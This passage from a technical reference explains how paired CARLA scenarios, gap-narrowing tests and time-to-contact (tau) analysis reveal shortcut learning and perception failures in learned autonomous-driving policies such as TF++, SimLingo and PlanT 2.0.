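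The changes fall into 17 classes, which the researchers group into four categories:

- Harmless additions, such as a work zone beside the road or a crowd on the pavement. The policy should drive on as before.
- New obstacles to steer around, such as a parked car at an odd angle or a work zone without its warning sign.
- New reasons to slow down or stop, such as an animal crossing the road or a partly covered stop sign.
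- New behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or staying behind people who are walking in the lane.

Fail2Drive uses the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) from Bench2Drive, and combines them in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{DS} \cdot \text{SR}}{\text{DS} + \text{SR}}.$$

The researchers extended a rule-based expert, which reads the true state of the simulator, to handle the new scenarios. It finished 95.3 per cent of the changed routes without an infraction, so impossible routes can't explain much of the learned policies' failures. But a camera might not reveal all the information the expert had. An expert's failure is also poor evidence that a route is impossible. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested a similar expert on a road where a vending machine stuck out into the lane. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs,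 although the car was 1.84 metres wide and always had at least 2.32 metres of free road.

Any single pair is unreliable because CARLA does not always produce the same result from the same setup. Bulat and colleagues ran one route five times with the same random seed and no change to the scene. Their driving scores included 53.7 and 32.2, the second 40 per cent lower than the first. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics diverged. Fail2Drive reduces this noise by running each policy with three seeds and averaging over many pairs.

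### Drops by policy and category

The table gives the harmonic mean on the familiar and changed routes. TF++ (TransFuser++) combines a camera with laser readings. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects, and the other five learned policies use only cameras.

| Policy | Familiar | Changed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
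| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TF++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 96.3 | 94.6 | −1.7% |

For PlanT 2.0, the gap is

$$\frac{64.8 - 86.4}{86.4} = \frac{-21.6}{86.4} = -25\%.$$

PlanT 2.0 finished 85 per cent of the familiar routes without an infraction, but only 58 per cent of the changed ones. Across the seven learned policies, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent and the harmonic mean by 16.3 per cent.

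A small drop can mean that a policy scored poorly to begin with. TCP lost only 9 per cent, but it was already failing most of the familiar routes. A low starting score can also make a small gain look large. UniAD's score for steering around new obstacles rose by 84 per cent, but only from about 7 to 13. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore limit their closer analysis to the four policies that scored above 70 on familiar routes. This table shows their scores on the changed routes, with the relative change in brackets.

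| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TF++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless additions | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |
| New reasons to slow down | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
| New obstacles to steer around | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
| New behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

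The large drops for new behaviour need careful interpretation because the familiar routes in that category don't contain the hazard. A blocked road is paired with an open road, and a work zone with a crossing pedestrian is paired with a work zone without one. So the drops show that the policies handle these hazards badly, but not that they could handle a more familiar version. Replacing a pedestrian with a deer is a better-matched comparison because the car must give way on both routes.

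One class almost exactly matches the braking-car example from the beginning of this reference. The vehicle ahead brakes hard in both routes, but its brake lamps are disabled in the changed route. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't report a separate result for this class. Their average for the whole group of new reasons to slow down, which includes it, is a loss of 7.2 per cent across the four policies. If the policies had relied on the lamps alone, the drop would probably have been larger.

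Newer systems score better. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), the policy BridgeDrive scores between 78.3 and 91.4 on the changed routes, depending on whether it has an additional runtime system. But a public set of routes gets easier to solve as developers study it, even if nobody trains on it directly.

### Shortcut, poor recognition or missing behaviour

A policy can fail a changed route because it relied on a shortcut that the change broke, because it didn't recognise the new object, or because it recognised the object but had never learned how to respond to it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

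PlanT 2.0's response to harmless cones is the clearest example of a shortcut. When a work zone stood in an adjacent lane, it carried out a full avoidance manoeuvre, as if the cones were in its own lane. It did the same for a mailbox on the centre line. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of each object, so it didn't misperceive where the cones were, and it is able to drive straight on. When the researchers removed the cones from a work zone that did block the lane but left the large warning sign in place, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. The same group had already found this reliance on cones by editing single scenes, and the closed-loop runs confirm that it makes the policy fail whole routes. An evaluator could measure how far the shortcut extends by moving the cones sideways in small steps and noting where the swerving stops.

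TF++ seems to rely on the warning sign instead. Its score in work zones fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the sign, while SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TF++ had learned the pattern that a CARLA work zone makes in the laser readings. This is possible, but the two policies differ in much more than their sensors, and TF++ was already failing most of these routes with the sign in place. Deleting the sign from the laser readings but not from the camera image would be a better test.

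Reactions to roadside crowds are harder to interpret. CARLA's standard scenarios include pedestrians only when they matter, so a policy could learn that any pedestrian is about to cross. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10 per cent slower when researchers made harmless additions to the scene, but this may be reasonable caution, since many careful drivers slow down a little near a crowd. An evaluator could compare how a policy drives past a crowd at the kerb and past the same crowd behind a railing. A policy that responds to the risk should slow down less when the railing is there.

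Failures to react to animals look more like a recognition problem. HiP-AD and TF++ were more likely to detect and react to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs or crocodiles. To check this, a developer could train the policy's perception layers to detect pigs from labelled pictures, without adding any driving examples. If the policy then braked for pigs, it had lacked only the ability to recognize them.

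Better recognition wouldn't fix everything, though. When unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, TF++ scored 23 and the other three scored between 11 and 12. In one example, the obstacle is clearly visible in TF++'s laser readings, but the policy doesn't detect it. PlanT 2.0 doesn't have this problem, yet it still scored only 12.

Another change replaced an emergency vehicle that takes the tested car's right of way with an ordinary car that does the same, and SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often. They seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles fail to give way, so they respond to the type of vehicle and not enough to its movement. An ambulance that stops at the junction would also test this, because a policy that relies on the type of vehicle would give way to it anyway.

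SimLingo did worst with people walking in the lane. Its score fell from 98.5 on the empty road to 19.7, and it collided on 87 per cent of the routes. It slowed down, so it had detected something. Its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, which suggests that it misclassified the pedestrians as traffic and did not predict that they would pause. But the commentary is weak evidence of what determines SimLingo's driving. Ling and colleagues ran it on Bench2Drive with and without generated language and found no clear effect on about 62 per cent of routes. A better test would be to replace the pedestrians with a cyclist riding at walking pace and pausing at the same points. If SimLingo also hit the cyclist, the problem would be following anything that slow rather than recognising pedestrians.

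The covered stop signs show how a scoring rule can make a system appear to fail. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of routes. It still stopped for the signs, but further back from the line, which CARLA penalises.

The most troubling example is the fully blocked road, where trucks, vans or hay bales close every lane for 60 seconds. In one run, TF++ correctly detected a vehicle across its path but planned to continue at full speed, and hit it. Poor recognition can't explain this crash or the 69.5 per cent fall in PlanT 2.0's score on these routes. The policies had trained only with obstacles they could drive around, so they may never have learned to stop and wait. They may instead have learned to do so only in response to cues that these roadblocks lack. An evaluator could find out which by using familiar vehicles and gradually closing the gap left to drive through.

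### Closing a gap in small steps

Bulat and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a road and narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 metres to zero in 12 steps. They classed gaps under 2.30 metres as blocked, to allow for the mirrors and a safety margin. At each width they measured how often a policy tried to pass, which they call commitment, and how often it passed without contact, which they call competence.

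TF++ stopped in all 12 runs with a blocked gap, so it can stop for a blocked road. Its collisions in Fail2Drive therefore probably depend on what blocked the road or how. TFv6, a later policy from the same line of work, also stopped in all 12. It usually attempted gaps wider than 2.82 metres and usually got through those wider than 2.84, so its decisions closely matched its ability. SimLingo attempted every gap, including the closed one, and usually passed cleanly only above 3.38 metres. It does seem to lack the behaviour of stopping for a blocked road, at least when parked cars are the obstacle.

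The driving score can hide this. SimLingo averaged 52.2 on the blocked gaps by pushing past the cars, while policies that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6 because they never finished the route. BridgeDrive also never stopped but averaged only 36.1, so the score doesn't consistently reward crashing. Fail2Drive avoids much of the problem by removing its roadblocks after a minute, so a policy that waits can still finish. Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, decision accuracy, which averages the share of clean passes where there is room and the share of stops where there isn't. A policy that always stops scores 0.5. Averaged over this test and two with oncoming traffic, TFv6 scored 0.60, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26.

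TFv6 did not judge gaps as well in other scenes. With a vending machine and two bins near the road, it did not pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stuck out into the lane, yet it always passed when the objects stuck out furthest. To test whether the type of object matters, the researchers placed 14 different objects so that each stuck out by 0.5 metres, leaving about 8 metres of free road. TFv6 passed 12 of them every time, but did not pass the vending machine in two of its three runs, and the same was true of a plastic chair. These four failures in 42 runs are only a hint that the type of object affects whether TFv6 passes, which more runs could confirm.

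Stopping for parked cars didn't mean a system would wait for moving ones either. In 29 runs of a left turn across oncoming traffic, TF++ never waited when the gaps were too short. TFv6 waited six times, and even the rule-based expert waited only 13 times.

The researchers also tested a simulated warehouse robot driven by a learned navigation policy, X-Mobility. Among stacks of cartons, the robot stopped at all 15 blocked gaps, but it also failed to go through 24 of the 35 gaps that were wide enough. After further training on demonstrations from two other warehouse layouts, one version went through every passable gap but also drove into all 15 blocked ones. Counting only successful passages would have made the training look completely successful.

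### Steering by navigation points

Closed-loop tests expose some shortcuts, but a policy can still score well on them by using others. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) investigated why the leading CARLA policies stayed in lane so well. Their steering errors should have accumulated, because the policies had learned from fixed recordings without special training in recovering from such errors.

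The explanation was in the route instructions. CARLA describes a route by a series of target points, which lie in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. The shortcut works like this:

1. In the training data, the expert's path always passes through the target points, so the policy learns to steer towards the next one.
2. On its own, the policy makes small errors and drifts from the centre of the lane.
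3. It continues to aim at the next target point, which brings it back to the centre and cancels the accumulated error.

To test this, Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of a policy called TransFuser, one with target points and one with only commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84 per cent of the average route and never strayed far from it. The version with commands completed 56 per cent and left the route about once per kilometre. When the researchers forced cars out of their lane, the policies with target points planned paths that bent towards the nearest point.

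The shortcut fails when the next point lies beyond a bend, because the policy steers straight at it, cutting the corner and entering the opposing lane. In one case, TransFuser's map of the road was quite accurate, but the planned path did not follow it. This resembles TF++ detecting a vehicle and still planning to drive at full speed.

Jaeger and colleagues traced the problem to a step that averaged the image features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded information about where things were. They replaced it with a component that preserves that information. They also added training images from shifted and rotated viewpoints so the policy could learn to recover using the images. Collisions with fixed objects such as poles fell from 1.04 per kilometre to 0.55 with the first change and to 0.10 with both. Their new policy, TF++, also predicts its path and speed separately.

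TF++ still receives target points, as do the policies on Bench2Drive, so good lane keeping in CARLA is weak evidence that a policy sees the lane. To test this, an evaluator could move all the target points a metre to one side without changing the road. A policy that uses the lane markings should stay in its lane. On a real road, the points would depend on a map and satellite positioning, and either could be wrong by a metre.

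### Comparing scores across different routes

Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe2Drive*, report much larger drops than Fail2Drive. They wrote 100 new CARLA routes, 75 of them through work zones, 10 with pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, and 15 with people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. They tested SimLingo and a version of TFv6 that they call LEAD:

| Policy | Bench2Drive driving score | Safe2Drive driving score | Relative change |
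|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD | 94.70 | 39.95 | −58% |
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 41.00 | −52% |

These results are worrying, but a smaller gap between paired routes would be stronger evidence of a shortcut. The Bench2Drive scores come from other routes, with different roads, traffic and hazards, so some of the drop may be due to harder driving that would lower any policy's score. Sahu and colleagues report no run by an expert policy, so we can't tell how much of the drop this explains.

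The overall scores also depend on the mix of hazards. SimLingo scored 33.3 in work zones but 69.7 on the routes with hidden people. If the three kinds of route counted equally, its overall score would be 52.9 and LEAD's would be 41.1, a difference of about 12 points instead of one.

The low scores also combine different failures. LEAD collided on 43 of the 100 routes and got stuck on 33. The stuck routes fit its hesitation around the vending machine and bins, and suggest that it is too cautious in cluttered scenes. Sahu and colleagues propose a stricter score that gives LEAD 11.9 and SimLingo 15.3, but most of that further drop comes from multiplying by a measure of ride smoothness.

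One case, in which a child runs across the road on a stormy night, is more informative than these totals. The child was visible to SimLingo for only 0.65 seconds before it hit the child at 36 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a car covers 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds and needs about 6.2 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so SimLingo could have avoided the child only by braking hard almost at once. The child was visible to LEAD for 1.2 seconds before it hit the child at 21 kilometres per hour. LEAD's collision is harder to excuse because it had begun to brake and then accelerated again.

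Sahu and colleagues could turn this into a paired test by running the same street on the same night without the child. If LEAD braked and accelerated in the same way, its braking was not a response to the child. They could also pair each work zone with the same road without one. Pairs can start from recorded traffic too. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the road user whose behaviour kept a scene safe, though its purpose is to generate dangerous scenarios.

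### What a failure in CARLA says about real roads

CARLA's images look artificial, its traffic follows scripts, and its physics has faults. When Bulat and colleagues checked 23 objects for the test of object types, seven tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road. A policy's failure in CARLA may therefore be weak evidence about how a car would behave on a real street.

Pairing partly addresses this objection. Both routes have the same artificial graphics, so poor graphics alone can't explain why a policy succeeds on one and fails on the other. Many of the new objects also come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones. PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images, yet it had the largest drop. A paired failure is therefore good evidence about what a CARLA-trained policy learned from its training data.

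A paired test in CARLA is much weaker evidence about a policy trained on real roads, where the regularities are different. In CARLA's standard scenarios, a pedestrian always affects how the car should drive. On a real street, most pedestrians are walking along the pavement, so a policy trained there has less chance to learn that any pedestrian is about to cross. A policy might also learn other shortcuts from real recordings that tests in CARLA would never reveal. The failure rates also don't measure how often a car would crash, because the researchers chose the scenarios for their rarity.

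Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, but they also argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary condition for robustness on the road, which seems too strong. A policy trained only on real images might fail in CARLA because simulated images differ from its training data, yet still drive well on real roads. The argument works better for policies trained in CARLA. If such a policy fails there when a warning sign is missing, there is little reason to trust it in an environment it wasn't trained in.

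To learn about a particular real car, an evaluator has to stage the pair for that car. The evaluator could use a test track, with a soft dummy present in only one of the two runs, or a simulator built from real recordings, such as RealEngine with its inserted vehicles. Bulat and colleagues consider simulators of this kind a natural next step, but still too demanding to run as many times as their method needs. They add that nobody has yet found a reliable way to certify distances in the rebuilt scenes, so an evaluator couldn't be sure whether a gap was wide enough for the car.

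## Setting visual cues against each other: distance, approach and passage

A paired route can show that a policy stops for a lorry, but not which visual cues determine when it brakes. The policy may be using the lorry's apparent size, how fast its image grows, or how low its wheels sit in the picture. These cues normally agree, so an evaluator has to build scenes where they disagree.

A test that sets visual cues against each other is ecological in Gibson's sense because it checks whether a system's actions depend on information available to a moving body. Most perception tests measure whether a system labels objects correctly, which doesn't show whether the car can still stop in time.

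A test can use Gibson's vocabulary without being ecological. Fouhey, Wang and Gupta (2015), in *In Defense of the Direct Perception of Affordances*, trained models to mark where in an indoor photograph a person could sit, stand, lie or reach. To produce the correct labels, they turned each scene's depth map into a grid of 10-centimetre cubes and checked at every cube whether an adult body would fit, with support underneath and free space above. The body is the same in every image, so a robot half as tall as a person would need different labels for the same rooms. The camera also never moves, and nobody acts on the answer.

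### Time to contact from a growing image

An object of width $W$ at a distance $Z$ fills a visual angle of about $\theta = W/Z$, in radians. If the distance shrinks at a speed $v$, the angle grows at the rate

$$\dot\theta = \frac{Wv}{Z^2}.$$

Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{W/Z}{Wv/Z^2} = \frac{Z}{v}.$$

The width cancels, leaving the time to contact at the current closing speed. A driver or a policy can therefore get this time from the image alone, without knowing the object's size, distance or closing speed.

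Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide and a truck 2.5 metres wide are both 40 metres ahead, and the gap to each is closing at 10 metres per second.

| | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Visual angle (rad) | 0.0450 | 0.0625 |
| Growth rate (rad/s) | 0.0113 | 0.0156 |
| Tau (s) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A policy that brakes when tau falls to 4 seconds treats the truck and the car alike. One that brakes when the growth rate reaches 0.0156 brakes for the truck now and for the car 0.6 seconds later, at 34 metres. That delay is too small for anyone to notice in ordinary traffic.

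Speed makes a bigger difference. If the closing speed doubles to 20 metres per second, the growth-rate policy brakes for the truck at 57 metres, with 2.8 seconds left, and must decelerate at 3.5 m/s². The tau policy brakes at 80 metres, still with 4 seconds left, and needs only 2.5 m/s². So a growth-rate rule that works well in a town could leave too little room to stop on a fast road.

*Real-time Single-workstation Obstacle Avoidance Using Only Wide-field Flow Divergence*, by Camus, Coombs and colleagues, describes a robot that steered and detected impending collisions using only the divergence of the optic flow, which measures how fast each part of the image is growing. For a flat surface straight ahead, the divergence equals $2/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time to contact. The robot wandered around a laboratory at 20 centimetres per second for as long as 26 minutes without a collision. A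 robot like this can be used to check a test for the use of image growth, because a test that finds none in it must be faulty.

### Where tau misleads

Tau gives the correct time to contact only if the closing speed is constant. If the vehicle 40 metres ahead is also braking at 2 m/s², the gap closes after 3.1 seconds instead of 4. When two cars travel at the same speed and the front one starts to brake, tau is infinite at first because the front car's image has not begun to grow.

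Tau gives the time until an object is level with the car, but not whether the car will hit it. *MobileNeTTT* (Boretti, Bich and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "time to transit" for the time until a robot passes a point beside its path. If the point's image lies a distance $d_i$ from the centre of the picture, this time is $d_i/\dot d_i$, which has the same form as tau. A parked car at the kerb therefore has a time to transit, just as a car in the lane does, and a policy also needs direction to tell them apart. On a straight course at constant speed, the car will hit an object that grows in the image while staying at the same bearing.

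Boretti and colleagues show that turning causes a further error. In an invented example, a robot drives at 5 metres per second towards a post that is 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side. The post's direction is about 0.1 radians from the centre and drifts outward at 0.025 radians per second. Dividing the angle by the drift rate gives the correct time, 4 seconds. If the robot turns towards the post at only one degree per second, the turn cancels most of the drift and the same calculation gives 13 seconds. An earlier system avoided this error by measuring only on short straight stretches and turning between them. Turning affects the growth of a whole object's image much less, because it shifts both edges by nearly the same amount.

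John Wann, a psychologist who studies steering, suggests that automated vehicles have an easier task here than people do. His paper *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* explains that a driver's eyes move to follow the road, so the still point in the flow on the retina is where the driver is looking, not where the car is heading. People make up for this with other information, such as the angle of their gaze. A camera can be fixed to the car's body, but it still turns with the car, so fixing it removes only part of the problem.

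Finally, a distant object's image may grow too slowly to measure. Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, the documentation of a software model of human drivers, gives the limit. If the smallest growth rate that the eye can detect is $\gamma$, tau is visible only below

$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{v\,\gamma}}.$$

Above that, the software treats tau as infinite. With $\gamma$ set to 0.003 radians per second for illustration, a car can be seen to be approaching 7.7 seconds before contact at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, but only 4.5 seconds before contact at 30 metres per second. Wann illustrates the same limit with a driver in a queue who doesn't notice that the car is slowly rolling forward.

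Cameras have a similar limit. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the image of a car 40 metres away is 45 pixels wide and, if the car is approaching at 10 metres per second, grows by about one pixel every tenth of a second. At 120 metres, it grows by an eighth of a pixel in that time. An evaluator testing whether a policy uses image growth should therefore place the object near enough for the policy's camera to register the growth.

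### Controlling the brake with the rate of change of tau

The psychologist David Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers use tau to control braking as well as to start it. The idea depends on how tau changes. While the car closes on a stationary object, $Z$ falls at the rate $v$, and braking reduces $v$ at the rate $a$. Differentiating $\tau = Z/v$ gives

$$\dot\tau = \frac{-v \cdot v + Z a}{v^2} = -1 + \frac{aZ}{v^2}.$$

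If the car does not brake, tau falls by one second every second. A constant deceleration that stops the car exactly at the object satisfies $a = v^2/2Z$, and substituting this into the equation gives $\dot\tau = -0.5$.

A $\dot\tau$ of −0.5 divides adequate from inadequate braking. A car travelling at 10 metres per second must brake at 1.25 m/s² to stop within 40 metres. If it brakes at 1.0 m/s², $\dot\tau$ is −0.6 and the car would need 50 metres to stop. At 1.5 m/s², $\dot\tau$ is −0.4 and the car stops after 33 metres. A driver who brakes harder whenever $\dot\tau$ is below −0.5, and eases off when it is well above, will stop in time without judging distance.

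Yilmaz and Warren (1995), in *Visual Control of Braking*, tested this hypothesis against the more conventional one that drivers work out the necessary deceleration from perceived distance, speed or size. People in their simulated braking task adjusted the brake in ways that would bring $\dot\tau$ back to −0.5. Later simulations were broadly compatible with this, but people braked less well when the display had no ground surface, which suggests they also used the ground to judge speed and distance.

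In *A Test of the Tau-Dot Hypothesis of Braking Control*, Rock, Greville-Harris and Yates tested Lee's $\dot\tau$ hypothesis in real cars. Drivers tried to stop as close as possible to a visual target, from different speeds and times to contact. The data gave little support to the hypothesis. The rival hypothesis was that drivers estimate the ideal deceleration directly and control that. Real driving supplies cues that a simulated display may lack, such as the feel of the deceleration, so the results of the two experiments may each hold for their own conditions.

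### When people follow size instead

The braking experiments compare theories that usually make similar predictions. A sharper method is to set up a scene in which two cues lead to opposite answers. The psychologist Patricia DeLucia did this with pairs of approaching objects, one large and far away, the other small and near. Suppose the small one is half a metre wide and 20 metres away, the large one is 2 metres wide and 30 metres away, and both approach at 10 metres per second. The small one arrives first, after 2 seconds, and tau gives the correct order. But the large one has the bigger image (0.067 radians against 0.025) and its image grows faster (0.022 radians per second against 0.013). In displays of this kind, people tended to say that the large object would arrive first.

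This size-arrival effect also changes when people act. When people had to jump over objects they approached from the same distance at the same speed, they jumped later over the small ones.

*Does Binocular Disparity or Familiar Size Information Override Effects of Relative Size* found that binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' views, could eliminate the effect, but only when the disparity was larger than the smallest that people can typically detect. Familiar size also eliminated it. Someone who recognises the object knows that its image is small because the object is small. A policy may likewise get the timing right by recognising a truck and then fail with an object it has never seen, so an evaluator should run the test with plain boards as well as vehicles.

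Smith, Flach and colleagues (2001), in *Monocular Optical Constraints on Collision Control*, found a similar pattern when people timed their responses to approaching balls. People responded earlier to larger and slower balls, and early in practice they consistently missed the largest and slowest. This counts against tau, because someone using tau would respond to every ball at the same time $t$ before contact. At that time, a ball of width $W$ and speed $v$ is at a distance $vt$, so its visual angle is $W/vt$ and grows at a rate of $W/vt^2$. Both values are larger for a large, slow ball, so a person who waits for either to reach a fixed value will respond to that ball too early.

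Smith and colleagues concluded that people used the angle and its growth rate as two separate variables. People did very well with faster balls after practising with slow ones, but less well the other way round. A driving policy might show the same asymmetry, so a test should include closing speeds above and below those in the policy's training data.

A follow-up, *Using Perceptual Boundaries to Control Braking Actions* (2004), applied the idea to driving. If people brake when a weighted sum of angle and growth rate reaches a threshold, their responses should fall on a straight line on a plot of one against the other. A tau rule also gives a straight line, $\theta = \tau\dot\theta$, but that line must pass through the origin. People drove a simulated vehicle from a standstill and stopped at a comfortable distance from an obstacle. The moments when they released the accelerator and began to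 brake fitted the tau rule. This is compatible with the result from real cars, because a driver could use tau to decide when to start braking and something else to decide how hard.

Researchers have separated steering cues in the same way. Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues describe a study by Bruggeman and colleagues in which people walked through a virtual world that shifted their direction of travel 10 degrees to the right. They veered off course at first but gradually adapted. They could have adapted by using either the curve of their own path or the mismatch between the target and the focus of expansion in the optic flow. The results favoured the optic flow mismatch.

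Tests of machines can use the same method as these studies, varying size, speed and distance separately and measuring when the response comes. The findings don't show that a machine should rely on tau, since people avoid most collisions using a mixture of cues that psychologists still dispute.

### How one network judged distance

A policy can also decide when to brake by estimating an object's distance $Z$ from a single image, and there are two simple ways to do this. If the object's real height $H$ is known, then $Z = fH/h$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length and $h$ is the object's height in the image. If the object stands on flat ground, then $Z = fY/y$, where $Y$ is the camera's height above the ground and $y$ is how far below the horizon the object touches the ground in the image. The second method works for objects of any size but requires knowing where the horizon is.

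van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which of these a depth network called MonoDepth used. The network had trained on KITTI, a collection of street recordings from a car with a fixed camera. They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others in three ways:

- As the simulated distance increased up to threefold, the car became smaller and moved up towards the horizon, as it would in reality. The network's estimates stayed close to the true distance.
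- The car moved up but kept its size. The network still followed the distance, with a slight overestimate and more variation.
- The car became smaller but its wheels stayed at the same place in the image. The network reported no change in distance at all.

MonoDepth was therefore using the point where the car met the ground. Further edits supported this. Removing the middle of a car made no significant difference, and its bottom and side edges alone were almost enough for the network to fill in the whole shape. The network did not detect a pasted fridge or a pasted dog as an obstacle until the researchers drew a dark shadow beneath it. Nearly every car in KITTI has such a shadow, so the shadow is a shortcut as this reference uses the term.

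A rule based on ground position is vulnerable to camera tilt. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, an object 40 metres away meets the ground 2.15 degrees below the horizon. With an uncorrected error of one degree, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{1.5}{\tan 3.15^\circ} \approx 27\text{ m} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1.5}{\tan 1.15^\circ} \approx 75\text{ m}.$$

The estimate is longer when the camera tilts down. A car's nose dips when it brakes, so an object can seem to move away just as the car starts to slow for it, and a policy that relied on this estimate might release the brake.

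MonoDepth corrected for part of the tilt. When van Dijk and de Croon shifted the horizon by cropping images at different heights, the network's estimated horizon moved 0.71 times as far. In unedited images, where the road and suspension caused smaller shifts, it moved 0.60 times as far. If an object's estimated distance follows the horizon in the same proportion as in the cropped images, about 0.3 degrees of the one-degree error remains uncorrected, and the object appears to be at 35 or 46 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. They also confirmed that tilt changed the estimated distances of obstacles.

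A taller vehicle would cause a similar error. If a developer mounts the camera 2 metres above the road but the network still calculates distance using a height of 1.5 metres, it will estimate that an object 40 metres away is 30 metres away.

In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019) trained a second network to find the fewest pixels from which a depth network could still produce nearly the same depth map. On street scenes, the selected pixels included some edges, such as a guard rail, but not others that were just as strong, such as a white line on the road. The area around the vanishing point was always prominent, which fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding because the vanishing point shows how the camera is tilted. The selected pixels also covered the interiors of small objects, which Hu and colleagues take as a hint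 that the networks recognise objects and use this for depth. Unlike the pasting test, however, this method can't show whether the network used a highlighted car's size or its position.

MonoDepth is an old network trained on one dataset, and van Dijk and de Croon left open whether other networks behave the same way. A network trained with many cameras, at different heights and angles, would probably rely less on a fixed horizon. Anyone who builds a policy on a newer depth model can test this prediction by repeating the three pasting conditions, which require only images and the model's output.

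### Whether learned agents use motion

LTF and DiffusionDrive, two of the policies in the pedestrian-removal tests, cannot use image growth because they read the sensors at a single moment. In the worked example of the car travelling 30 metres behind another, a lead vehicle moving at the same speed and one moving 10 metres per second slower give identical images if the lamps are off. A policy that receives only one image and its own speed has to plan the same response to both. It can respond to the difference only a little later, when the gap has become visibly smaller.

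Giving a policy several images makes motion available without ensuring that the policy uses it. Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects*, trained simulated robot arms by trial and error to catch, follow or juggle moving balls. They varied only how the agent received motion:

- In two flat, two-dimensional tasks, agents that saw the last two images hardly did better than agents that saw one.
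- In two three-dimensional tasks, agents with one or two images failed to learn the task at all.
- Agents that also received the optic flow, computed by a separate network, learned all four.
- Agents that received the current image and its difference from the previous one nearly matched the flow agents on one of the two-dimensional tasks and matched them on the juggling task.

A network given two images could compute the difference image by subtraction, so the difference image adds no information. The agents with two images failed to learn to use the information they had, which Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training. They also gave some agents a mask that marked the moving ball. These agents did worse than those with optic flow, so flow helped with more than finding the ball. Flow gave a smaller advantage when the ball moved more slowly.

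These were small networks, and a larger one learned motion from rewards alone on some of the tasks. The result is still a reason to test any policy that takes several frames as input. An evaluator can keep the final image and the car's own speed the same and change only the earlier frames, so that the vehicle ahead has been growing in the image in one history and has stayed the same size in the other. Extra frames also make the copycat problem possible.

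A robot can navigate by time to contact without measuring image growth. Boretti and colleagues' network takes two successive images and estimates the depth in each cell of a coarse grid, 20 cells wide and 10 high. The software divides each depth by the robot's speed, which gives the right time to contact for walls and other stationary objects and avoids the errors that turning causes. On KITTI, about 90 per cent of the depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, and the program ran at 97 frames per second on a small onboard computer.

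Dividing depth by the robot's own speed gives the wrong time to contact when the object is also moving. If a robot travelling at 1 metre per second is 4 metres behind another moving at the same speed, the calculation gives 4 seconds, although the gap isn't closing. If the other robot is instead coming towards it at that speed, the calculation still gives 4 seconds, although they will meet in 2. Frequent updates reduce the danger, but an evaluator who tested only with stationary obstacles would find no difference between this method and tau.

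### Printed roads and printed children

A picture of a road on a flat surface puts recognition in conflict with nearly every other source of information. Suppose a car approaches a wall 20 metres away at 10 metres per second, and a photograph on the wall shows a parked van that seems to be 60 metres ahead. Over the next second, the image of a real van at that distance would grow by a fifth, but the image of the printed van doubles, like everything else on the wall. The printed van's tau at the start is 2 seconds instead of 6. If the car moves sideways, the printed van does not shift against the printed road behind it, so there is no motion parallax. Laser readings show a flat surface across the lane.

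Gerstenecker and colleagues included this conflict in Fail2Drive as the Wall scenario. A large wall blocks the road for 60 seconds, and the policy should stop and wait until it disappears. Four of the five walls carry a full-size photograph of a road, and the fifth shows bricks. The researchers analysed four policies closely, and all four fell from a score of about 100 on the paired route, which has no wall, to zero with the wall.

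SimLingo failed in two ways. At one wall, it detected an obstacle and tried to change lanes to avoid it, which caused a collision. At another, it adjusted its planned path to match the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle in it. TF++ also failed to detect or react to the wall, although its laser readings don't depend on what is printed there.

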